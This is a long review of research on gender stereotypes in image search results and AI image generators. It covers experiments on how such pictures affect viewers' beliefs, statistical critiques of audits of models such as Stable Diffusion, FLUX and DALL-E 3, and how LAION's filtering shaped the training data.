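To test the effect on viewers, Kay and colleagues first asked participants what percentage of the workers in various occupations were women. They hid the purpose among questions about education, growth and prestige. Two weeks later, each participant saw a page of eight pictures for the same occupation, in which the researchers had set the number of women, and chose one picture to illustrate the job. The participant then estimated the share of women again. With all shares written as numbers from 0 to 1, the results fit this equation:

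second estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × first estimate + 0.070 × share of women shown

The pictures had a statistically significant but small effect. Replacing a page of eight men with a page of eight women would raise the average estimate by 7 percentage points. The equation predicts an increase of only about 1 point if Google had raised the share of women in its "CEO" results from 11 percent to the true 27 percent.

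Years of seeing image results might affect beliefs even if a single page has little effect. Cultivation theory, developed to study television, holds that people who keep seeing the same portrayals gradually come to think the world is like that. But the participants' first estimates give some reason for doubt. They had presumably seen media portrayals of work for years, yet their estimates tracked the labour statistics closely, explaining about 72 percent of the variation between occupations. Estimates that fit this closely could still overstate the share of men overall. But the Americans in the experiment by Richter and colleagues overestimated the share of men among nurses, whereas pictures that exaggerate gender differences between occupations should have led them to underestimate it.

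People already know about nurses and surgeons from hospital visits and their families, so a few pictures add little to their knowledge. Vlasceanu and Amodio tested the effect of pictures when people know almost nothing about a job, using four unfamiliar trades: chandler, draper, peruker (wigmaker) and lapidary. Each of the 130 American participants saw pages of pictures with nine men for every woman for some trades and equal numbers for others. Before and after seeing the pictures, they said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job.

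At first, most participants chose a man. After seeing pages with equal numbers of women and men, they named a woman in 58 percent of their answers, compared with 31 percent after the mostly male pages. They then chose between a female and a male job candidate. The published test statistics imply that they picked the woman about 64 percent of the time after the balanced pages and 39 percent after the mostly male ones. In a follow-up with 137 people, pages with 70 percent women shifted the answers towards women.

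These differences are much larger than those Kay and colleagues found, partly because a forced choice between a man and a woman can turn a slight leaning into a complete switch. The participants' unfamiliarity with the trades probably matters too. They had no other information about who does these jobs and no reason to suspect that the pictures were unrepresentative, so it was reasonable to treat the pictures as evidence. The result may therefore apply best to children, or to adults learning about a new occupation. It gives little reason to expect that one page of image results would change whom an experienced manager hires as a nurse.

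### Searching for pictures instead of text

In their 2024 study, Guilbeault and colleagues also compared image and text searches about occupations, using a nationally representative sample of Americans, of whom 423 finished the task. One group found and uploaded a picture of each of 22 occupations using Google Images. A second group found and uploaded written descriptions using Google News. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants moved a slider from −1 (female) to 1 (male) to show which gender they most associated with an occupation.

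The researchers compared the strength of these ratings, ignoring which gender they favoured, on a scale from 0 (no association with either gender) to 1 (the strongest possible association). The average was 0.06 higher in the picture group than in the text or control group, which differed from each other by only 0.001.

If slider ratings were shares of men, a difference of 0.06 would equal a move from 70 to 73 percent. This conversion only gives a sense of the size, because the slider recorded associations rather than estimated shares. The material that participants had found differed by 0.42 between the picture and text groups, about seven times as much as their ratings did. Ratings differed much more for some occupations. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group, but the researchers picked this example from 54 occupations.

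The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the researchers had published their plan in advance and the experiment repeated an earlier one with a similar result. The slider may not have captured a change in participants' general view of each occupation, however. They rated it just after choosing a picture for it, so they may have answered with that picture in mind. Guilbeault and colleagues describe the effect as priming, in which something a person has just seen influences the next response. An average difference of 0.06 would matter little for one person's decision. It could matter more across millions of searches if it lasted and affected behaviour, but the slider ratings cannot show whether it does.

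To detect effects that people might not report, the researchers added an implicit association test, in which participants sorted words as fast as they could with two keys. Sorting faster when male words shared a key with science words, and female words with arts words, counted as an implicit association. The picture group scored 0.11 higher than the control group, a significant difference, and the text group scored about halfway between them. If there were no real difference between pictures and text, a gap at least as large as the observed 0.05 would still occur by chance about 9% of the time. This is only weak evidence that pictures affect implicit associations more than text does.

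Three days later, only the picture group still scored significantly higher than the control group on the implicit test. Douglas Guilbeault, the study's lead author, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that the effect was "not a flash in the pan". However, psychologists disagree about how reliable the implicit test is, and the researchers call their results from it suggestive. They put more weight on the slider results, which they collected only on the day of the experiment.

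In a similar experiment on age with 459 people, Guilbeault and colleagues asked participants to upload a picture of someone in an occupation and then estimate the average age of people who do that job. Those who uploaded a woman gave an estimate 5.5 years lower than those who uploaded a man for the same occupation. The pictures may not have caused this difference, because participants chose their own. Someone who already thought of dancers as young women, for example, may have picked a picture of a young woman for that reason.

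Comparison with the control group, which saw no pictures of occupations, gives a better idea of the effect. People in that group estimated an age 2.15 years lower when they believed that an occupation was mostly female than when they believed it was mostly male. Among people who uploaded pictures, the corresponding gap between women and men was 0.84 years wider. This comparison does not fully solve the problem, because only a study that assigned the pictures at random could show how a picture of a young woman affects an estimate.

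### AI-generated pictures of financial managers

An image generator can produce a much more uniform set of pictures than a search engine, which draws on many sources. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85 percent of the results showed white men. According to the figures they cite, men of all races make up 44 percent of financial managers in the United States.

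The experiment had 100 participants. In each of 100 rounds, they saw six faces, a woman and a man from each of three racial groups (white, Asian and Black), and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed generated pictures in sets of three, each for 1.5 seconds, about as long as people look at an image on a phone, and repeated the first task. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4 to 38.2 percent. In a comparison group that viewed abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28.4 to 27.3 percent. The two changes differ by about 7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1 to 13.

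The pictures combined gender and race, so the figure for white men does not isolate the effect of gender. Across all three groups of women, participants chose a woman in 46 percent of rounds before seeing the generated pictures and 42 percent afterwards. Most of the fall was in choices of Asian women, while the share for white women hardly changed. The effect on gender alone was therefore probably smaller than the figure for white men suggests, and race clearly played a part.

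The participants' choices shifted even though they knew that an AI system had made the pictures. A label saying "AI-generated" might therefore not remove the effect, although the researchers did not compare labelled with unlabelled pictures. In another task in the study, participants judged the movement of dots with help from a computer program that made systematic errors. They took on some of its bias and underestimated its influence on them. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long such effects last.

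### From beliefs to choices

Viewers also choose which pictures other people will see. When Kay and colleagues asked participants to pick a picture for a business presentation, they were more likely to pick one showing the occupation's majority gender, even after the researchers controlled for how professional and competent the pictures looked. The odds of choosing a picture of a man were about twice as high for an occupation with 90 percent men as for one with 10 percent, though this estimate is rough and the true ratio could be anywhere from barely above one to about four. Female and male participants made similar choices. Participants also gave higher ratings to whole pages of results that matched the stereotype.

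These preferences could keep a skew going. If editors publish the more typical picture, search engines will find it on more pages. A company that judges its results by users' satisfaction would also have a reason to leave the skew in place. Kay and colleagues did not follow pictures through this cycle. They expected that more balanced results might lower users' ratings at first, but thought ratings could recover if people came to see the occupations as more balanced.

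Image results could affect careers through a different belief. A student may know how many engineers are women and still decide from the pictures that she would not fit in. Metaxa and colleagues studied this by showing people search results with different proportions of women and people of colour. Both proportions affected how people saw an occupation and whether they felt they would belong in it, and the responses depended on the viewer's gender and race. An average across all viewers, such as the 0.06 on the slider, could therefore understate the effect on people who are underrepresented in the pictures.

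Reports of feeling out of place are closer to career decisions than estimates of the workforce are, but they are still survey answers. The hiring choices in Vlasceanu and Amodio's experiments were hypothetical, and participants faced no consequences for choosing badly. To connect search results to careers, a study would have to vary what students saw over months and record the courses and jobs they applied for. Even then, the effect of the pictures would be hard to separate from that of parents, teachers and the people students meet at work.

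## Gender in AI-generated pictures of people at work

To audit an image generator, researchers give it the same request many times and count the women and men in the pictures. Each picture starts from new random noise, so the count comes from a sample, as in an opinion poll. Its usefulness depends on how the researchers word the request, how many pictures they generate and how they decide which gender each picture shows.

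### Wording the request and generating enough pictures

Audits of occupations use neutral prompts, but the exact wording still affects the pictures. When Vandewiele and colleagues typed only "a surgeon", the models often drew several people, so the researchers asked for "a portrait of a surgeon" instead. They also added phrases such as "ultra realistic photography", because five of 100 trial pictures had not looked like photographs. They replaced 68 other pictures that showed either a woman and a man together or nobody.

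The usual formula for the margin of error, at the 95 percent confidence level, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of men in the sample, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of pictures. When half the pictures show men, the margin is about 22 percentage points for 20 pictures and 10 points for 100.

Gupta and Brown asked OpenAI's GPT-image-1 for 20 pictures of cleaners and got 13 men, or 65 percent. The margin of error is 21 points, so the model's true share of men could be from 44 to 86 percent, a range that includes a slight majority of women. If 65 of 100 pictures had shown men, the range would have been 56 to 74 percent, and they could have said with some confidence that the model draws most cleaners as men.

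The formula doesn't work when every picture shows the same gender, because it gives a margin of error of zero. All 20 of GPT-image-1's construction workers were men, but a model that drew women in 14 percent of pictures would still draw 20 men in a row about 5 percent of the time. If 100 pictures all show the same gender, the corresponding figure for the other gender is 3 percent, and for 500 pictures it is 0.6 percent. The 500 female nurses that each model drew for Vandewiele and colleagues are therefore much stronger evidence than 20 would be.

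Small samples also distort averages over many jobs. Suppose a generator is equally likely to draw a woman or a man, and an auditor takes four pictures of each job. Many jobs will come out three to one or four to nothing by chance. The average skew score, which measures distance from an even split on a scale from 0 to 0.5 (one gender only), will be about 0.19 even though the generator has no skew. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) took four pictures for each of 1,057 requests. The best of their five models, OpenAI's DALL-E 3, had an average score of 0.195. If they calculated this request by request, chance could explain nearly all of it. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's average of 0.381 is too high to be explained by chance.

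### Deciding who looks like a woman

Some auditors label the pictures themselves. For *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) had one person label the gender in 576 pictures and a second person check a fifth of them, and the two agreed every time. Software is faster, but it makes mistakes that affect the result in a predictable way:

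measured share of men = m × a + (1 − m) × b

In this equation, m is the true share of men, a is the share of pictures of men that the software labels correctly, and b is the share of pictures of women that it labels as men. If the software gets 4 percent of each gender wrong, an even split still looks even, but a set of 100 pictures of female nurses appears to include four men. Equal errors therefore make a skew look milder than it is. If the software mislabels mainly women, it overstates the share of men in every job, most of all in jobs where the model draws mostly women.

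Software that must label every figure "man" or "woman" also hides which figures are ambiguous. *Beyond Content* (Saeed, Raza and colleagues, 2025) had three AI models vote on each picture, with "neither" as an option. It left the "neither" pictures out of its percentages, although some kinds of request produced more of them than others. Klassert and colleagues discarded pictures in which software could not find a clear face. This removes more pictures from jobs with masks and helmets, and could change the gender count if, for example, a model puts masks on male surgeons more often than on female ones.

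Vandewiele and colleagues left out commercial products because companies hide the text they add to requests and can change it, or other settings, without telling anyone. DALL-E 3 automatically rewrites what users type, and Klassert and colleagues noticed that it also translates German requests into English. An audit of such a product shows what pictures customers receive, but not what the model would generate from their own words. Weinmann and colleagues generated their pictures in two rounds four weeks apart to reduce the risk that a temporary change at one company would determine their results.

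### From DALL-E 2 to the open models of 2025

Most early audits tested DALL-E 2 and the first versions of Stable Diffusion. According to Gupta and Brown, Bianchi and colleagues found in 2023 that both models drew occupations according to old stereotypes rather than the current workforce. Luccioni and colleagues tested 150 occupations in the same year and found that the images showed mostly men and mostly white people. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues report in *Strike a POSE Auditing and Undoing Gender Depiction Bias in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) that Sun and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 drew women smiling with their heads tilted down.

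Vandewiele and colleagues tested five of the best open-weight models of 2025, according to a public ranking based on users' votes, and the older Stable Diffusion XL, because many people still use it. The nurses in the pictures were all women, and the surgeons were mostly men except in FLUX.1-dev. The study also tested three other hospital jobs.

The results for these jobs were less uniform. Cardiologists were at least 92 percent men in five of the models and 73 percent men in FLUX.1-dev. Hospital directors ranged from 17 percent men in FLUX.1-dev to 100 percent in Qwen-Image, with HiDream-I1-dev at 43 percent. Paramedics ranged from 9 percent men in FLUX.1-dev to nearly 100 percent in HunyuanImage 2.1.

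FLUX.1-dev is an exception to the usual pattern for surgeons, but it is not balanced either. It drew mostly women in four of the five jobs, including 77 percent of surgeons, 83 percent of hospital directors and every nurse. In the US workforce, 22 percent of surgeons are women, so FLUX.1-dev has a larger workforce gap (+55 points) than the models that drew only men (−22). But its surgeons are closer to an even split, with a skew score of 27 against 50 for those models.

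Qwen-Image, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, varied gender the least. All but one of the 1,500 cardiologists, surgeons and directors it generated were men. Stable Diffusion XL, which is about two years older, drew directors as men 82 percent of the time.

### Twenty jobs in four generations of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown tested a wider range of jobs, ten that men have historically dominated and ten that women have. They generated 100 pictures of each job with each of four models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL and 3 Medium, for a total of 8,000. The DeepFace classifier labelled 76.4 percent of the pictures as showing men. The share was 77 percent for the two oldest models, rose to 81 percent for XL and fell to 70 percent for 3 Medium.

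Programmers and construction workers were at least 97 percent men in every model's pictures, and firefighters at least 94 percent. Although 3 Medium produced the fewest men overall, 98 percent of its airline pilots were men, compared with 80 to 88 percent in the first three models. About 91 percent of American pilots are men, so the older models had shown too many women.

The models also seemed to draw men in jobs that mostly women do. Across the ten historically female jobs, 57.6 percent of the pictures carried the label "man". Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew 17 percent of teachers as women, compared with 74 percent in the US workforce. Stable Diffusion XL drew 31 percent of hair stylists as women, compared with 92 percent in the workforce. If these figures are right, the models tend to draw men in almost any job rather than simply following stereotypes, since the stereotypical hair stylist is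 a woman.

### A disagreement about nurses

Results for nurses cast doubt on this conclusion. DeepFace labelled 40 percent of Stable Diffusion XL's nurses as men, but Vandewiele and colleagues, who checked the pictures by eye, found no men among 500 nurses from the same model. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) tested the model again with 180 pictures of nurses and found 99 percent women. They labelled their pictures with another AI model, GPT-5-mini, which agreed with the consensus of three people 83 percent of the time on various features of 1,200 pictures.

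Chance cannot explain the gap between 0 and 40 percent in samples of this size. Wording might contribute, because the hospital audit asked for portraits and Gupta and Brown also asked for people at work. But Kolli and colleagues found few men, even though they used one of Gupta and Brown's five wordings, "a photo of a nurse", and put nurses in various places and activities.

Picture size could also affect the results. Gupta and Brown ran all four models at 512 by 512 pixels to suit an ordinary graphics card. Stability AI designed Stable Diffusion XL for pictures about twice as wide and high, and at smaller sizes it often crops or distorts people. A distorted face may look more masculine to a classifier that learned from real photographs. However, DeepFace also labelled 35 percent of the nurses from Stable Diffusion 1.5 as men, and size cannot explain that because Stable Diffusion 1.5 normally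 works at 512 pixels.

The classifier is therefore a likely cause. It labelled between 35 and 42 percent of nurses as men in all four model generations, which differ in design and training. A shared labelling error would explain this more easily than four models happening to draw about the same share of male nurses. Gupta and Brown also used a setting that makes DeepFace return a label even when it finds no face.

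Gupta and Brown's check of 50 pictures does not rule out such an error. The pictures were a random sample from all 20 jobs, so probably only two or three showed nurses. The software could be right about nearly all construction workers and wrong about many nurses without the check revealing it.

If DeepFace labelled 40 percent of all women as men and made no mistakes about men, the equation for labelling errors implies that the true share of men would be 61 percent across all 20 jobs instead of 76, and 29 percent in the historically female jobs instead of 58. Men would still be in the majority overall, but the apparent reversal in jobs such as teaching and hairdressing would disappear. If DeepFace mislabelled only 15 percent of women, the true split in the historically female jobs would be even.

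Klassert and colleagues provide some independent evidence, having used different software, FairFace, on pictures of 151 occupations from five models. With English requests, women made up 72 percent of the faces in health care and social services and 56 percent in office and administrative jobs, but only 26 percent in technical jobs and 14 percent in construction and maintenance. Their categories are too broad to settle the figures for teachers or hair stylists, but the results fit ordinary stereotypes better than a general preference for men. The male majorities that Gupta and Brown found among programmers and construction workers are reliable in any case, because DeepFace would have had to mislabel nearly every woman to produce them by mistake.

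### Adjectives that change the gender

Some prompt words affect the gender of the people pictured even though they do not mention gender. Vandewiele and colleagues asked for plain portraits and for "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" and "neutral" ones. The table gives the share of men for some of the combinations, each based on 100 pictures.

| Model and job | No adjective | "Beautiful" | "Corporate" |
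|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, surgeon | 17% | 5% | 67% |
| FLUX.1-dev, cardiologist | 90% | 43% | 96% |
| HiDream-I1-dev, hospital director | 72% | 15% | 25% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, hospital director | 99% | 50% | 93% |
| Qwen-Image, paramedic | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| HunyuanImage 2.1, surgeon | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding "beautiful" to the request usually produced more women where the plain request left room for change. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, it cut the share of men among paramedics from 79 to 21 percent. The effect of "corporate" is less consistent than Vandewiele and colleagues suggest when they link it to men in general. It raised the share of men by 50 percentage points among FLUX.1-dev's surgeons but lowered it by 47 points among HiDream-I1-dev's hospital directors. Even "neutral" lowered the share of men among HiDream-I1-dev's directors, from 72 to 46 percent.

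Each model's overall figures therefore depend on the mix of wordings. Women made up 77 percent of FLUX.1-dev's surgeons on average across all five wordings, and 83 percent when the prompt had no adjective. Auditors who used only "corporate" would have found a majority of men and concluded that the model followed the usual stereotype.

Weinmann and colleagues found a similar effect without naming any job. In spring 2025 they prompted DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL for portrait photographs of a "person", a "competent person" and a "warm person", with 192 pictures for each wording. Women appeared in 73 percent of the "person" pictures, 23 percent of the "competent person" pictures and 71 percent of the "warm person" pictures. With Stable Diffusion XL, 88 percent of the "person" pictures showed women, but all 64 "competent person" pictures showed men. Between the same two prompts,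 the share of women fell from 84 to 42 percent with Midjourney and from 48 to 28 percent with DALL-E 3.

Stable Diffusion XL drew mostly women when the request gave no job or trait. This is evidence against a general tendency to draw men whatever the request, and the words for jobs must account for many of the men it draws at work. Weinmann and colleagues had expected more men even for "person". They suspect that companies' attempts to correct an earlier shortage of women may have produced the female majority, but they could not test this from outside the companies.

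Gupta and Brown measured the effect of sentence structure by comparing five wordings, including "a headshot of a teacher" and "a person working as a teacher". For each job, they calculated the standard deviation of the share of men across these wordings. The average over the jobs rose from 9.6 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and they conclude that newer models are more sensitive to phrasing. But each wording had only 20 pictures, and for a job with 79 percent men, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points. The effect of chance is hard to work out because Gupta and Brown reused the same random starting noise for every wording, but it could account for much of the variation. The shifts of 50 points or more in the hospital pictures, based on 100 pictures for each wording, are far too large to be due to chance.

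### What happens in other languages

An English request for "an accountant" leaves gender open. A German speaker has to choose between the masculine *Buchhalter* and the feminine *Buchhalterin*. Many Germans use the masculine form for anyone in the job, so a request for a *Buchhalter* may be neutral or may mean a man. If a generator draws a man, it may have learned the literal meaning of the noun rather than a stereotype about accountants.

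To compare languages, Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues built MAGBIG, a collection of 3,630 requests in nine languages (*Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, 2024). Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish have gendered nouns for people, English and Japanese mark gender only in pronouns, and Chinese and Korean mark it in neither. If grammar were the main cause of the skew, requests in the first five languages should produce the most skewed pictures.

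Friedrich and Hämmerl (2025) report strong gender skews that differed between languages. The Technical University of Munich, which took part in the research, reports no clear link between the skew and grammar (TUM, 2025). Spanish requests produced a much stronger skew than French ones, although both languages distinguish female and male job titles in the same way. A model may have been trained on different pictures with Spanish captions than with French ones, or it may process one language better, but this comparison is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

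Requests could avoid gendered nouns by describing the work, as some in MAGBIG do with phrases such as a person who manages finances for others as a profession. Friedrich and Hämmerl found that such phrases had limited success and that the pictures matched the requests less well. Klassert and colleagues tested similar phrases and requests for groups. In all five of their models, these produced less skew than job titles, but still more than the benchmark for a randomly varying model. A description can also suggest a different job, which may partly explain the change in gender. For example, managing other people's finances might suggest a banker instead of an accountant.

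Klassert and colleagues conclude that gender and ethnic skews are stronger with German requests, but their results by category show a weaker gender skew for most kinds of work. Women's share in construction and maintenance, for example, was 14 percent with English requests and 30 percent with German ones. The German figures appear to include requests with feminine nouns, which specify a woman. If these made up a quarter of the German requests and always produced women, the rest would have shown only about 6 percent women in construction. In health care and social services, the same calculation lowers women's share with German requests from 59 to 45 percent, compared with 72 percent with English ones. Under these assumptions, German requests without feminine nouns produced a higher share of men than English requests in both kinds of work.

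Results for job titles alone support this reading. With the masculine German noun, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Playground v2.5 each drew over 80 percent men. Playground drew about 70 percent men for English job titles.

Comparing the pictures with German instead of American labour statistics also changed the result. Klassert and colleagues found that the models did not generally exaggerate the gender imbalance in the German workforce, and four of the five showed a higher share of women in technical jobs than the statistics do. The comparison is rough because they could match the 151 job titles only approximately to broad sectors.

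#### Nouns whose grammar goes against the stereotype

Saeed and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of grammatical gender by using nouns whose gender conflicts with the stereotype. The French *une sentinelle* and the German *die Wache* are feminine, but both mean a guard, whom most people imagine as a man. The researchers chose 40 such nouns in each of five languages and translated them into English and Chinese for comparison. In April 2025, they generated 28,800 pictures with DALL-E 3, Ideogram v3 and Flux 1.1 Pro.

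Masculine nouns raised the share of men in the pictures from 22 percent for the English translations to 73 percent. Feminine nouns raised the share of women only from 28 to 38 percent, and with DALL-E 3 they sometimes lowered it. In German, 25 percent of DALL-E 3's pictures for feminine nouns showed women, compared with 53 percent for the English equivalents. Saeed and colleagues suggest that companies' work on English requests may explain why feminine nouns appear to have so little effect, but they did not test this.

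Some of the difference for masculine nouns may come from meaning rather than grammar. For example, the researchers translate the German word *Wildfang* as "tomboy". A tomboy is a girl, but a *Wildfang* can be any wild child, so a picture of a boy would be reasonable for the German word but wrong for the English one. A French request with a masculine noun also contains several other masculine words. The experiment therefore shows the effect of the whole masculine request and may overstate the effect of the noun's gender alone.

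It also leaves out the job titles that people use most, pairs such as *der Doktor* and *die Doktorin*, because Saeed and colleagues wanted nouns with only one form. With paired titles, a user can easily get a picture of a woman by asking for one, but a German who uses *Arzt* to mean a doctor of either gender may not realise that the model treats the word as a request for a man.

### Unusual settings and a second person

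People rarely ask for a picture of a worker without describing a setting. Kolli and colleagues tested whether the setting changes the person shown. They used FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image to generate 66,240 pictures of 92 occupations, with no particular setting, in a fitting workplace, and in a place and activity unrelated to the job.

Nurses were women in about 99 percent of pictures from each model, and the share of women varied by no more than 5 points between the three kinds of scene. Dancers and flight attendants were women at least 98 percent of the time, carpenters were men at least 97 percent of the time, and mechanics were men at least 94 percent. The background and framing changed much more than the people did. Kolli and colleagues chose these jobs as examples of stable associations, so the results are not typical of all 92 jobs. Still, moving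 a nurse from a ward to a park is unlikely to produce a picture of a male nurse.

GPT-5-mini, the labelling software, may reproduce stereotypes itself and be more likely to label a blurred figure as a woman if it wears a nurse's uniform. This would exaggerate the skew, whereas the suspected DeepFace error would hide it. The risk looks small for nurses, because the people who labelled the hospital portraits also found only women.

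Gender stereotypes that a developer has reduced in pictures of one person can return when a prompt asks for two. *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (Wan and Chang, 2025) tested DALL-E 3, which had improved on pictures of one person, by asking for one person in a stereotypically male role and another in a stereotypically female role. The contrast between the roles often led the model to put a man in the first and a woman in the second. A count of men and women would score such a picture as perfectly balanced, so an auditor has to record who has which job.

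*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* covers 3,217 everyday situations, not just occupations, with 200 pictures for each from five models. That sample size gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points for a single situation when the true gender split is near even.

### The man works and the woman poses

Modern generators usually comply when a user asks for a female firefighter, so counting the men and women in such pictures reveals little about stereotypes. The models may still show her differently from a man in the same job. Chakraborty and colleagues studied this by generating pairs of pictures from identical random noise, using prompts that differed only in whether they asked for a woman or a man doing a given job. They used 20 jobs and four models: Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Σ.

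Earlier audits had looked for features chosen in advance, such as smiles. Chakraborty and colleagues instead had an AI model describe each picture under eight headings, including activity, gaze and objects, and told it never to mention or infer gender. They grouped similar descriptions into a list of features, and the model checked every picture for each one. They fixed the list before comparing women with men so that they could not pick the features that happened to differ most.

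In all four models, men were more often doing the job or looking down at their work, and women were more often idle or posing for a portrait. Men more often held work tools, such as a firefighter's hose or a judge's gavel, and women smiled more. For 18 of the 20 jobs, including jobs that employ few men, PixArt-Σ was more likely to show the man working than the woman.

The difference in activity between women and men depended on the job. When Chakraborty and colleagues asked for a photograph of a woman or a man without naming an occupation, both tended to pose. When the request named a chef, the man cooked and the woman faced the camera. The difference tended to be larger in jobs that few women do (correlations between −0.40 and −0.65 across the four models, significant in three). The woman in the picture is therefore more likely to be only posing when a user asks for a female electrician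 to counter a stereotype than when a user asks for a female hairdresser.

The models shared the general pattern but differed in which jobs showed it most. When the researchers ranked the 20 jobs by the size of the gap, the correlations between pairs of models ranged from only 0.04 to 0.45. A publisher who checks one model therefore cannot assume that the same jobs will need attention in another.

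Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of job and model, by an average of 1.8 to 9.1 years depending on the model. The gap also appeared in plain portraits. In three models it widened as the typical pay for the job rose, so female lawyers and executives looked especially young compared with their male counterparts. Software estimated the ages and could have mistaken make-up or smooth skin for youth. But Guilbeault and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in online pictures of celebrities, whose real ages they knew.

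Weinmann and colleagues looked for smaller signals that psychologists have linked to low status. They asked DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL for portraits of "a man" or "a woman", 384 of each. On average, women's heads tilted sideways by 7.7 degrees and men's by 5.6, while women's faces filled 10 percent of the picture and men's 13 percent. Results differed greatly between platforms. Everyone in DALL-E 3's portraits smiled and almost no one in Midjourney's did, while Stable Diffusion XL gave women's and men's faces the same amount of space. Among people who smiled, women smiled more broadly. A developer who corrects only the numbers of women and men may leave all these differences in how they are portrayed.

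### Where the models agree and where they differ

The best-supported results are for the jobs with the strongest stereotypes. Models from several American, European and Chinese developers draw nurses as women and mechanics, carpenters and construction workers as men in almost any setting. FLUX.1-dev drew most hospital staff as women, but it does not draw more women than men in general, since Kolli and colleagues found that 97 percent of carpenters and 94 percent of mechanics in images from a FLUX.1 model were men.

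Changing the wording of a prompt also has little effect on the share of men and women in these jobs, partly because of arithmetic. In the study by Weinmann and colleagues, the word "competent" multiplied the odds of a picture showing a man by nine. That would raise the share of men from 50 to 90 percent, but only from 0.1 to 0.9 percent. An adjective might therefore multiply the odds by the same amount for nurses as for hospital directors, and an audit of 100 pictures could still find no male nurses.

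For jobs with a less extreme gender skew, the gender shown depends much more on the model and the wording of the prompt. Paramedics and hospital directors were mostly men in some models' pictures and mostly women in others', and adding a single adjective sometimes changed the majority from men to women within one model. Job titles in other languages can shift the pictures further towards men, but the size of the shift varies even between languages with similar grammar. Differences in pose and age are more consistent in direction, although their size varies. The evidence on pose at work comes mainly from one study of four open models.

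Newer models may behave differently, but a model's age doesn't reliably predict how. Gupta and Brown's results rose and then fell over four generations of Stable Diffusion, and the newer Qwen-Image was more rigid than Stable Diffusion XL. The commercial systems in these audits, such as DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and GPT-image-1, date from 2025 or earlier. None of the audits tested OpenAI's Images 2.6 or a video generator, so their figures may not apply to either.

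Such a test need not cost much for still pictures. Saeed and colleagues paid 4 to 8 US cents per picture in 2025. At those prices, 100 pictures of each of 20 jobs would cost $80 to $160. Auditors would still have to label the 2,000 pictures, and they would not know what the company had added to their requests.

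## The part played by training data, and what changing the data does

A common explanation for skewed pictures is that the training data are biased, which is plausible because a generator learns only from examples. Researchers can compare a model's output with its training data to see whether the same occupations mostly show men in both, but this doesn't test whether the data cause the skew. To test that, they can train similar models on different data and see whether the results change.

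### How web pages become training data

The best-known public collections of captioned pictures come from LAION, a non-profit. For *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to find pictures with alt text, a short description that website owners add for screen readers and search engines. They dropped duplicates, tiny files and descriptions shorter than five characters. They then used CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures to captions, to score how well each picture fitted its text, and discarded every pair that scored below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. About 413 million pairs remained.

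In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) repeated these steps with slightly lower thresholds to build a larger collection. They discarded about 90 percent of 50 billion pairs based on CLIP scores alone, leaving 5.85 billion. They tagged potentially offensive pictures instead of removing them, and advised developers not to use the collection in products without first studying the biases of the resulting models. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of the collection. After links to suspected images of child sexual abuse were found in it, LAION released a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025).

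Developers knew early on that such data contained stereotypes. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) quotes the team behind Parti, a Google image generator trained partly on LAION-400M. The team acknowledged that an audit had found stereotyping, pornography and violence in that dataset, and warned that models could reproduce these problems on a larger scale.

Researchers often call web collections "unfiltered" or "uncurated", which usually means only that nobody applied one particular filter. CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, is the unfiltered starting point for DataComp, a benchmark for comparing ways of selecting data. CommonPool's developers had already removed duplicates and anything that software flagged as explicit, and the collection only ever included pictures with alt text.

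The CLIP step affects who is left in the data. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied it to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool and kept the top 30 percent. They used Amazon's face analysis software to label perceived gender in about 11,000 single-face pictures. Pictures of men outnumbered pictures of women by 42.1 percent before filtering and 63.9 percent afterwards, a rise in men's share from about 59 to 62 percent. A second labelling method showed a smaller rise, from about 56 to 58 percent.

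Hong and colleagues also compared captions that contained the same word but mentioned different genders. Captions with "technology", "career" or "person" passed the filter more often if they also mentioned a man, and captions with "queen" or "girl" passed more often if they mentioned a woman. One possible explanation is that CLIP gives higher scores to pictures that fit a stereotype. A photograph of a female surgeon captioned "surgeon" might then score lower than one of a man and be filtered out, even though its caption is correct. The comparison doesn't prove this, because Hong and colleagues point out that websites that show more men may have better alt text.

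Other filters can have the opposite effect. LAION also built a program that predicts how attractive people will find a picture, and the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion learned from pictures it had rated highly. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.2 billion pictures that had passed the program's lowest threshold. In the small group with the highest ratings, captions mentioned women more often than expected by chance, and men less often. Many of these pictures came from sites where artists and photographers show their work, so the extra women may be posing for portraits rather than doing a job. A developer who uses both filters would have to count the male and female surgeons in the remaining pictures to know whether the share of women had gone up or down.

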